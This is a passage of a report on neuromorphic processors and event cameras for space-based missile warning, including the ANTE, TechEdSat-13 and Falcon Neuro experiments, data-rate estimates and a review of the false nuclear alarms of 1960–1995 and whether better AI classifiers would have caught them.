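The AI Neuromorphic-computing Technology Experiment (ANTE) went into orbit on 11 November 2023 aboard FalconSAT-X. Air Force Academy cadets designed and built the satellite and operate it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Extraordinarily Special’ Satellite Built by Cadets Launches into Orbit*. AFRL's *Neuromorphic Computing for Space* calls ANTE a "pathfinder" for processing several kinds of intelligence data aboard future Space Force satellites. AFRL hopes such chips will run on about a tenth of a watt, which would let a small satellite keep one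 on all the time. AFRL's description of ANTE gives no results and does not name the chip.

NASA seems to have a better claim than AFRL to the first neuromorphic AI computing in space, although AFRL says ANTE was the first. NASA's TechEdSat-13 carried a Loihi chip, the predecessor of Loihi 2, into orbit on 13 January 2022. NASA has also published more about how its chip performed. In *TechEdSat-13*, Murbach, Salas and colleagues (2022) list 15 sessions in which the satellite ran small AI programs, including one that learned in orbit from data on spacecraft faults. In three of the early sessions, no program reported success. The success rate later reached 90 per cent, then fell to 66 per cent in the last session listed.

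Part of the trouble was the cold, because the sessions began at around −5 °C and the chip had to warm up before it worked properly. This was a respectable result for a payload that the team developed, tested and integrated in 12 weeks. But the longest sessions lasted less than four hours, and a warning satellite has to work continuously for years. Its operators would have to keep the processor warm between missile launches, and the heater would use some of the power that the chip was supposed to save.

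Some AI hardware with "neuromorphic" in its name is conventional. *Neuromorphic AI Onboard*, a European Space Agency project page, describes satellite processing units that use ordinary Nvidia GPU modules. AI in orbit also does not depend on neuromorphic chips. AFRL (2026) reported that a neural network had controlled a small satellite's orientation without human intervention, and presented this as an advance from using such software to manage sensors to using it to steer the spacecraft.

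### The radar contract and the Sandia machine

Two other projects are less closely related to nuclear warning than they sound. In one, BrainChip is working with Raytheon under a $1.8 million contract, awarded by AFRL in 2024, to run micro-Doppler analysis on the Akida chip. Moving parts such as rotor blades add their own small shifts to the frequency of a radar echo, and these shifts help to tell a drone from a bird or a walking person from a vehicle.

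AFRL's original call for proposals, which HigherGov's *Mapping Complex Sensor Signal Processing Algorithms onto Neuromorphic Chips* reproduces, was broader. AFRL asked for a general way to move radar and radio software onto neuromorphic chips, and gave examples such as detecting moving ground vehicles and decoding communications. The call does not mention missile warning. BrainChip suggests that the results could be used in missiles, drones and defences against drones.

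One requirement in the call would apply to any warning system. Contractors must confirm that the chip's outputs are deterministic (the same input always produces the same output) and match a simulation. SpiNNaker2 might fail this test because its processors can fall out of sync under heavy load. AFRL seems to have made more than one award under this title, since HigherGov's *FA875025CB006* records a contract of nearly the same value with another company, Information Systems Laboratories.

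The other project is Braunfels, the SpiNNaker2 machine at Sandia. Sandia writes that it will explore how neuromorphic computing can affect "the nation's most critical nuclear deterrence missions". The funding suggests that this means work on warheads rather than warning or launch. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Neuromorphic computing for nuclear deterrence solutions*, the money comes from the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US warheads. The programme supplies the computer simulations that the United States relies on instead of explosive nuclear tests. Its director, Thuc Hoang, attributes the interest in neuromorphic chips to the power and cooling that large computers now need.

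Sandia's list of possible uses fits this account: optimisation, scientific computing, neural networks that incorporate the laws of physics, and random walks, which can simulate how particles scatter through a material. The listed use closest to missile warning is "neural networks for remote sensing inference", or software that interprets data from distant sensors. Sandia does not say what the sensors would look for. Nothing in either announcement concerns launch decisions, and "nuclear deterrence" here mostly means designing and maintaining the weapons.

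### What a missile-warning sensor has to do

The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, is building a large group of satellites in low orbit to detect and track missiles. Under the Space Force's call for proposals, *Affordable IR Sensors for Proliferated LEO Missile Tracking Constellation*, an infrared sensor for these satellites must work at wavelengths of 3 to 5 micrometres, be sensitive enough to detect missile plumes, survive at least five years of radiation in low orbit and fit on a small satellite. It should also cost at least 30 per cent less than comparable sensors.

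The call accepts "novel or proven approaches", so a company could offer an event camera even though the call does not specify one. FENCE's mid-wave camera works in about the right band. Whether it could meet the other requirements depends on how well it handles five problems: dim targets, bright cloud, movement, absolute brightness and radiation.

**Dim targets.** Event cameras get noisier as the light fades, which would make it harder to track a coasting warhead. In *Noise Filtering Benchmark for Neuromorphic Satellites Observations*, Arja, Marcireau and colleagues (2024) recorded satellites with an event camera on a ground telescope. They picked 100 of the noisier recordings and labelled each event as star, satellite, faulty pixel or noise. Satellites produced the fewest events. Existing noise filters often struggle with such recordings because their designers assumed busier scenes, where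 losing some of the signal does little harm. With a faint satellite or a warhead, the filter may remove most of the signal.

The pixels also respond more slowly in poor light. Before Falcon Neuro had recorded any lightning, McHarg, Balthazor and colleagues modelled it in *Falcon Neuro*, using response times of 0.53 and 1.6 milliseconds for two camera settings in indoor light. They multiplied these by 17 for a dark scene, which gives about 9 and 27 milliseconds. At the slower setting, the camera would respond to a faint object about as slowly as a conventional camera taking 30 to 40 pictures a second. The faster setting can add noise across the whole sensor. Newer sensors may do better, and infrared detectors have noise of their own, so these figures are only a rough guide to FENCE.

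Because an event sensor responds to proportional changes in brightness, it can miss a plume against a bright background. Suppose a plume adds 30 units of light to a pixel. Over dark sea with a brightness of 100, this is a 30 per cent rise, which is enough to trigger an event at the 22 per cent threshold used earlier. Over sunlit cloud with a brightness of 400, the same plume adds only 7.5 per cent and triggers nothing. A conventional 14-bit sensor, which can distinguish about 16,000 levels, would record the extra 30 units in both cases, though noise and drifting cloud might still hide them.

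Lowering the threshold would recover the plume but also let in more noise and cloud. Designers can reduce the glare by choosing wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs. All the lightning that Falcon Neuro recorded was at night, which is consistent with bright cloud hiding flashes in the daytime but does not prove it.

Event cameras save less data in low orbit because the whole scene is always moving. Falcon Neuro's downward camera sweeps over about 1,350 kilometres of ground in three minutes, or 7.5 kilometres a second. Each pixel covers 320 metres, so every coastline and cloud edge crosses about 23 pixels a second. The new missile-tracking satellites are also in low orbit and would face the same problem unless they turned to keep one area in view.

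A satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, moves with the Earth's rotation, so its view of the Earth is much steadier. The difficulty there is jitter, the small vibrations of the spacecraft. If a pixel covers one kilometre, tilting the satellite by about a six-hundredth of a degree shifts the picture by a whole pixel, and sharp cloud edges may all trigger events at once. Capogrosso and colleagues cite work in which event cameras tracked stars from a shaking spacecraft. Software can calculate the shaking and correct for it in that case because stars are points of light in known positions on a black background. The same correction is harder with clouds because they change shape.

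**Absolute brightness.** Warning systems use the brightness of the exhaust to help identify a missile. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so software would have to add those changes to a known starting brightness. With the threshold of 0.2 used earlier, a fivefold rise produces eight events. After each event, however, a pixel briefly cannot record changes, so it may miss part of a fast rise. If it records only five of the eight events, the software would calculate a rise of 2.7 times instead of about five.

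Engineers can add the missing brightness information. Some event cameras also take ordinary frames, and the sensor chosen for Falcon ODIN can also measure the background light level, according to an abstract published by SPIE, the optics society. That measurement would not give the brightness of a plume in a particular pixel. It might be more promising to pair a conventional infrared sensor, which measures brightness, with an event camera, which follows rapid changes. Capogrosso and colleagues mention an experiment called VANTAGE that combines visual images and events in this way. But carrying two sensors would eliminate much of the saving in weight and power.

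*Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor* (Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues, 2021) reports a radiation test in which an event camera spent two days in a neutron beam at Los Alamos with its lens cap on. An hour in such a beam is equivalent to many years of exposure to neutrons from cosmic rays. The camera kept working and recovered quickly after each pulse of the beam, but the neutrons produced bursts of false events, some in clusters and some in streaks across the sensor. Software that looks for small moving objects would have to reject those streaks.

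The result is encouraging but incomplete, because most radiation in space consists of protons and heavier ions. Falcon Neuro's survival for more than two years is also encouraging, though the space station's low orbit is fairly sheltered from radiation. Capogrosso and colleagues still regard immature hardware as the main obstacle to using event cameras and neuromorphic processors in space. A US government research call, *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025), lists radiation-hardened neuromorphic processing among the technologies the government wants developed. Marchand (2025) reports that the company Frontgrade Gaisler has a Swedish government contract to commercialise a radiation-hardened chip that combines Akida with a conventional processor.

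### When events produce more data than pictures

The effect of movement on data is easy to calculate. A conventional sensor with one million pixels, 14 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces

1,000,000 × 14 × 30 = 420 million bits a second (420 Mbit/s).

For an event camera of the same size, suppose that each event takes 64 bits. If 0.1 per cent of the pixels fire 100 times a second, the camera produces

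1,000 × 100 × 64 = 6.4 Mbit/s,

which is about 66 times less. If jitter makes 10 per cent of the pixels fire at that rate, it produces 640 Mbit/s, about half as much again as the conventional sensor. The break-even point is an average of 14 × 30 ÷ 64, or about 6.6 events per pixel per second.

Falcon Neuro's measurements help show which case is more realistic. McHarg and colleagues found an average of 53,444 events a second across their recordings, or about 1.2 a second for each of the 43,200 pixels.

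| Case, for a sensor with a million pixels | Events per pixel per second | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional frames | – | 420 Mbit/s |
| 0.1% of pixels firing 100 times a second | 0.1 | 6.4 Mbit/s |
| Falcon Neuro's average rate | 1.2 | 79 Mbit/s |
| 10% of pixels firing 100 times a second | 10 | 640 Mbit/s |

At Falcon Neuro's average rate, an event camera would produce about a fifth as much data as the conventional sensor. That saving is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold reduction that DARPA gives for sparse scenes. The rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation two and a half times the average. At two standard deviations above the average, the event camera would produce more data than the conventional sensor.

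These figures are for uncompressed data, though engineers can compress both frames and events, and an infrared camera with different optics would behave differently. The timing of the peaks is a bigger concern for designers. A conventional sensor produces the same amount of data whatever it sees, so engineers can build a radio link and a processor to match, but an event camera produces the most data when the scene changes most. If a flash made the whole scene five times brighter, each of the million pixels would generate eight events, or 512 million bits in total, which is more than the conventional sensor produces in a second. The electronics would have to delay or drop some of these events. A nuclear explosion in view of the satellite might cause such a flash, when commanders would badly need the data.

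Even in peacetime, Falcon Neuro's link to the ground cannot carry its recordings in real time, so it stores them first, and most last three minutes or less. FENCE's built-in processor is meant to solve this problem by discarding irrelevant events before they leave the camera. Its usefulness on a satellite would depend heavily on how well it distinguishes a plume from a cloud edge, which no public test has measured.

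### The conventional alternative

Little seems to be public about the processors on the missile-tracking satellites now being built. The usual choice for this kind of work is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Radiation-tolerant versions have long been used in space. Even Falcon Neuro uses an FPGA to control its event cameras, time the events and filter out noise.

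An FPGA suits the basic task of finding a small bright spot. It can subtract each picture from the one before, correct for movement and mark whatever stands out, all in a fixed number of steps. If this takes 100 operations for each of the million pixels, 30 times a second, the total is three billion operations a second, which would need about a thousandth of a watt at the Jetson Orin Nano's published efficiency.

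A real system would need far more power, because chips draw power when idle, moving data uses energy and radiation-tolerant parts are usually less efficient. But even a thousandfold increase would bring the total to only about one watt, close to what Akida drew while idle. A neuromorphic processor would therefore save little power on simple detection. The case for using one is stronger if a satellite has to run a large neural network all the time, for instance to distinguish between types of missile, and if the network's neurons fire rarely enough.

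| | FPGA or conventional accelerator | Neuromorphic processor |
|---|---|---|
| Record in space | Long for FPGAs, shorter for GPUs | A few experiments since 2022 |
| Radiation-hardened versions | Available for FPGAs | In development |
| Time taken per picture | Fixed in a well-designed FPGA | Often varies with activity |
| Best suited to | Regular frames, predictable loads | Sparse events, one stream at a time |

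Much of the processing can be done on the ground instead of in orbit. I-Connect007's *RTX's Advanced Ground System for Space-based Missile Warning Now Operational* describes FORGE, a Raytheon ground system that processes infrared data from SBIRS satellites. Computers on the ground can draw as much power as they need, and engineers can repair or replace them.

Sending full pictures to the ground is also safer because a crew that doubts a warning can examine data that the satellite's software would otherwise have discarded. The Falcon Neuro team could reject city lights because people reviewed the recordings. A satellite that processed everything on board could preserve this check by storing the raw data for a while and sending the relevant part on request, but the request and reply would use some of the short time available for assessment.

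### Milliseconds and minutes

Raytheon promises "much quicker threat detection and response time" from its camera. A conventional camera running at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, and an event camera could remove most of that wait. If software needs ten pictures to detect a missile reliably, faster sensing could save at most about a third of a second.

In the earlier example of an intercontinental attack, 15 minutes remain after radar contact for assessment, advice and decision. A third of a second is 0.04 per cent of that, too little for the president to ask another question and far less than crews would take to read out their reports. Detecting the plume ten seconds sooner, with a more sensitive sensor or a better-placed satellite, would gain 30 times as much time.

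The time saved matters much more in the uses that Raytheon does list. An interceptor closing on its target at three kilometres a second travels 100 metres in 33 milliseconds, which can determine whether it hits. A faster camera may therefore be very useful for missile guidance but do almost nothing for a nuclear decision, even though the same company might sell it for both.

### What is in use

None of these agencies and companies claims to have put a neuromorphic chip or an event camera into an operational warning satellite, and there seems to be no public example of one. None describes a neuromorphic chip in a system that advises on or carries out a nuclear launch. The public record is incomplete, since warning satellites are among the more secret parts of the US military and far less is known about Russian and Chinese ones. But the 2025 research call still included a request for radiation-hardened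 neuromorphic processing, which suggests that the basic parts were not yet ready.

Official plans go somewhat further than current use. AFRL wants ANTE to lead to data processing on Space Force satellites and hopes event cameras will detect missiles. An official at a US Navy laboratory, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Navy*, hopes to fly computers that recognise objects of interest and send only the relevant data directly to "scientists and warfighters". These plans cover the sensing stage and perhaps part of the assessment stage.

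*Neuromorphic Computing for Autonomous Space Operations*, a commentary by infineospace, goes further and describes satellites that would use event cameras and spiking networks for real-time "threat mitigation". The threats are debris and satellites that approach too closely, and no official programme is behind the proposal. A neuromorphic system that orders a nuclear strike would also need software to judge whether an attack is under way and the authority to act on that judgement, neither of which the chip provides.

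## False alarms that reached the nuclear chain of command

Warning systems have raised false alarms of attack since the first long-range missile radars came into service in 1960. The best known were American ones in 1960, 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995. These cases are the best evidence of how warning systems fail and how people discover the errors in time.

The US government has declassified many of the memoranda that officials wrote about the alarms of 1979 and 1980, while accounts of the other three alarms rely more on recollection and journalism. Even for the well-documented alarms, popular versions often include details that the documents don't contain.

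### How often the system raised an alarm

The most detailed counts come from two US senators who investigated the warning system after the alarms of June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference call between four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon command centre, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), the predecessor of STRATCOM.

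Duty officers held a missile display conference whenever sensor data needed explaining. This ranked below the threat conference and the missile attack conference, and only a missile attack conference would have included the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
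| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven routine conferences a day and considered a possible threat to North America about twice a week. Most of the routine conferences concerned infrared signals from sources other than threatening missiles, or a change in a sensor's position.

Real objects in flight set off two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, part of an old rocket was about to fall out of orbit, and a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, wrongly identified it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned the White House aide William Odom at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles in an exercise near the Kuril Islands,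 and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Papers at the National Security Archive show that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

Other official counts are much lower. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had no confidence in any of them. Brzezinski was probably counting only alarms that reached a formal assessment by the commander. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

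The number of alarms caused by faulty equipment is unknown. NORAD told senators that its computers or communications might send out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such errors before June 1980.

### 1960: the moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the new BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* puts the number of missiles in the dozens. The radar was receiving echoes from the moon, which was rising over Norway.

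A radar calculates an object's distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from 3,000 miles away returns in about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If a computer matches the moon's echo to one of these later pulses, it will calculate that the moon is only a few thousand miles away. This is probably why the system at Thule misidentified the moon and underestimated its distance.

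It is unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. Gulf News repeats a claim by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, that the report put NORAD on its highest alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, says only that people quickly understood the report to be false. If this was one of Brzezinski's seven false alarms, NORAD's commander never expressed confidence in it, so a maximum alert is less likely but still possible.

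The public record also does not seem to show who identified the moon as the source of the echoes, how long this took or what engineers changed. Varying the interval between pulses would help a computer recognise late echoes, and software can also reject echoes from the direction of the moon, but both remedies would require someone to anticipate the moon's echoes first.

### 1979: a simulated attack on live displays

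On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass attack. The National Security Archive puts the apparent attack at 1,400 missiles, including more than 200 from submarines. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

The missiles were part of a simulated Soviet attack that NORAD was using to test software for a new computer system, the 427M. The U.S. Space Force says the plan was to use an off-line backup system, but the simulated attack somehow reached the live displays.

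NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, wrote in a March 1980 letter, held at the National Security Archive, that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. He could not say whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the more definite popular version, in which a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer.

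The best account of the response is a memorandum to Carter from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, dated 20 November 1979, which Odom sent to Brzezinski to pass on (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD, and Brown writes that officers there noticed within a minute that the two sets of data did not match. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. A threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

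By then the military had begun to react. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no US nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert.

Several retellings contradict Brown. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their planes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports only that Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning. This is consistent with Brown's version, since crews can receive a warning and stay at the same level of alert. His version is probably closer to the truth than the claims of a full alert. He wanted to reassure Carter, but he was writing a top-secret account 11 days after the event to a president who could have asked for the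 logs.

Brown told Carter that NORAD had made a repeat impossible by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that on 5 March a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as genuine because a switch was set wrongly. Staff recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted.

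NORAD had seen the danger of testing on live equipment before November 1979. It had asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive. A separate test facility began operating in September 1980.

The alarm also worried the Soviet government. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Brezhnev's concern was reasonable, because precautions taken during a false alarm can look like preparations for an attack. After the later alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with one of their own. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

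### 1980: a faulty chip

The first sign of trouble in 1980 came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the backup centre's showed 9,000. Both cleared after six seconds. NORAD began an investigation but had not yet found the fault when a much longer alarm started at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, is the main source for the times below.

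| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly from BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles and, shortly afterwards, 220 that have already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
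| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's conclusions to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A 46-cent integrated circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so "000" might become "002" or "200". NORAD's own displays received their data by a different route, so its staff saw nothing wrong. They had no way to see what their equipment was sending.

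SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced the command posts the alarm was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The 220 missiles that had supposedly landed should have been another clue. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

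Even so, the alarm went on for half an hour. All the command posts already thought the data were wrong when the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference. The conference was meant to end the incident formally and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedures required it to prepare its airborne command post whenever such a conference met. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours.

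On 6 June the false missile warnings recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The official accounts give different reasons, though both could be true. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, while the Department of Defense says that a software change failed to stop it. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes, and NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Later tests could not make the chip fail again, so it is only the likely cause.

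The fixes dealt with much more than the chip:

- NORAD removed the missile numbers from its line-checking message.
- It added a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that went off if it transmitted a real warning.
- It added error-checking codes to its messages.
- SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting crews.

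In the simplest kind of error check, the sender includes the sum of a message's digits. If a message of zeros is sent with a sum of 0 and a fault later changes one zero to a 2, the receiver's sum no longer matches and the receiver can reject the message. NORAD used a more powerful version called a cyclic redundancy check. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the changes should prevent similar alarms. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers.

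### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms is probably told about the wrong one. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Odom then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to call the president, Odom called a third time to say other warning systems had detected nothing.

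The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. June seems the better fit. The alarm that night began at 2.26, and SAC's display showed 200 missiles and later another 2,020, for a total of 2,220. The National Security Archive has since published Odom's remark that he monitored the Pentagon's conference call on 3 June and found it "eerie". *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a press report listed as NTI's, also includes the Pentagon's statement that the November alarm was not urgent enough to notify top officials.

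The date of the call affects how alarming the story is. If it came in June, command posts were already concluding that the data were false while the White House was hearing of an all-out attack. The president's closest adviser on the subject might have woken him with a warning that the duty officers no longer believed.

### 1983: Petrov and the satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the political background as very tense, with the United States preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe.

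The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflected off high cloud towards the satellite and looked like rocket exhaust. If so, the error occurred at the sensing stage, unlike the errors behind the American alarms of 1979 and June 1980.

Petrov judged that the alarm was false. Physics Today gives three reasons: he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was the strongest but took several minutes to arrive. Petrov held to his view while the satellite system was still reporting new launches.

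Accounts disagree about what Petrov did next. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) says that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says that Petrov did report up the chain of command and told his superiors he thought the alarm was false. In Podvig's account, Petrov did his job well, and the decision remained with his superiors.

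Podvig also doubts that Petrov prevented a war. The claim assumes that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning policy. The National Security Archive records that it did, but Podvig thinks people wrongly attribute the American posture to the Soviets. Even under such a policy, Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, which would never have come.

Despite its title, NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says only that Petrov's decision "may have" prevented a nuclear war. If he had reported that the attack was real, that night would surely have been more dangerous, but no public document shows that his report would have been enough to cause a launch. Little reliable information is available about how the Soviet Union corrected the warning system.

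### 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a rocket rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from Andøya, Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket was large, had several stages and climbed steeply, so the radar crew thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. A single such missile could begin a larger attack by exploding high above Russia and blinding the radars.

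Norway had told Russia about the rocket launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The crew's warning went up the chain of command and, by the usual account, activated the briefcase that links the Russian president to his nuclear commanders. After tracking the rocket for some minutes, officers could see that it was not heading for Russia. It came down in the sea near Svalbard. The obvious remedy was to make sure that launch notices reached radar crews.

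President Boris Yeltsin said publicly the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. His statement is the main evidence that Russia came close to launching, but it is not very strong evidence. Activating the briefcase lets a president consult his commanders and does not by itself prepare missiles for launch. Yeltsin may also have wanted to look vigilant during the unpopular war in Chechnya. NTI's account of the incident is titled "When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase", and little more than that is known. No public Russian document seems to show when he received the alert, what his officers told him or whether he considered a strike.

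### Would a better classifier have helped?

The most common proposal for using AI in warning systems is a better classifier, which is software that sorts signals into categories such as "missile" and "not missile". Better classifiers would have helped in only some of these false alarms.

| Alarm | Would a better classifier have caught the error? | What exposed it | Did a person cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
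| 1960, moon | Yes, if its designers had allowed for the moon | Unclear | The designers overlooked the moon |
| 1979, test data | Probably not | No matching satellite or radar data | Possibly |
| 1980, chip | No | No sensor data; displays that disagreed | Not directly, but people designed the message format |
| 1983, sunlight | Perhaps | Petrov's judgement, then radar | No operator error is known |
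| 1995, rocket | Only partly | The rocket's path | Somebody failed to pass on the notice |

In 1979 a better classifier might have made things worse. A simulation that tests a warning system has to resemble an attack, so a classifier that was very good at recognising attacks would have been very confident that this one was real. In June 1980 the fault occurred after the stage at which a classifier would have analysed the sensor data. Even if the classifier had correctly found no missiles, the faulty chip would still have changed the zeros to twos.

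The 1983 satellite alarm is the strongest case for using a classifier. Given enough examples of sunlight on cloud, software could learn to distinguish it from a rocket plume, and might then tell them apart faster than a person. But the Soviet system was new, so its engineers would have had few recordings of unusual reflections, and classifiers tend to do worst on conditions missing from their training data. The Norwegian alarm was a different problem because the object really was a large rocket. A classifier might have recognised its type, but the most useful information was in a letter from the Norwegian government.

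Simpler software would have helped more in 1979 and 1980. A program could have compared NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data and flagged the contradiction in a fraction of a second, whereas people took a minute or more. NORAD added automated error checks of this kind after June 1980. They test only whether the data are consistent, not whether an attack is under way.

Comparing sensors also has limits. On 6 March 1980, the false data came from a satellite ground station, so NORAD's warning might have matched the satellite data. Staff caught the error immediately because everyone involved had received notice of the test 72 hours earlier. Radar would eventually have contradicted the satellites too. An automated system would need the same information and a way to tell when a test schedule was wrong or out of date.

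Petrov's reasoning would be hard to automate safely. A programmer could write a rule that classifies any attack by only five missiles as a false alarm, but an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership or the command system, and the computer would then dismiss a real attack. Petrov also considered that the satellites were new and might be unreliable. An automated system could do this only if its designers had given it a realistic estimate of its reliability.

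People in the system sometimes acted almost automatically too. In June 1980 SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. He did so twice within minutes, even though NORAD reported nothing. This did little harm because the bombers' engines could easily be shut off again. The same instruction for launching missiles would have been catastrophic, whether a person or a machine carried it out.

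### Safeguards and luck

Some defence specialists think that accounts of these false alarms greatly overstate the danger. Peter Huessy, writing in Warrior Maven, points out that the United States had never convened a missile attack conference and concludes that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated. Hart and Goldwater also rejected the idea that the United States had been close to launching nuclear weapons in June 1980. In their view, people had correctly evaluated a machine error.

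The documents largely support this reading of the American alarms. No one person stopped them; officers at several posts had data from independent sensors, procedures for comparing it, and commanders who could say that there was no attack. Crews needed a presidential order to launch, and the alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended several steps short of one. Even Petrov, in the Soviet case, had radars to confirm his judgement.

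But the safeguards worked under fairly easy conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that tensions were low in November 1979, which made officers more sceptical. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who wrote *The Limits of Safety*, argues that the same alarm could have turned out worse during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and were reluctant to admit that the command system had deeper faults. The return of test data in March 1980 supports him, because NORAD had fixed only one of the ways the error could occur.

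Officials were also less confident in private than in public. Before the failures of 1980, Odom had argued against launching Minuteman missiles on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive. In a memorandum to Carter on 7 June 1980, Brown wrote that the latest alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious. A week later he recommended telling the public that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Brown's statements could both be true if the human checks never fail, which the false alarms could not prove.

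False alarms can also make crews slower to believe a real warning. Brown worried about this in June 1980, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers so good at recognising bad data could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. If operators learn to expect errors from a system, they may be less likely to cause an accidental launch, but deterrence may also weaken.

All five alarms ended without a launch, but this is a poor guide to the chance of failure, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no records showing it was false. That chance has to be estimated in other ways. The list is also incomplete. The former launch officer Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts, and Russia has published nothing like the American memoranda.

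## How reliable an automated warning would have to be

A warning system's detection rate is the share of real attacks that it reports. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it reports an attack on a day when there is none. Engineers can try to estimate both from tests, but a president who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the prior probability.

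### Why most alarms could be false

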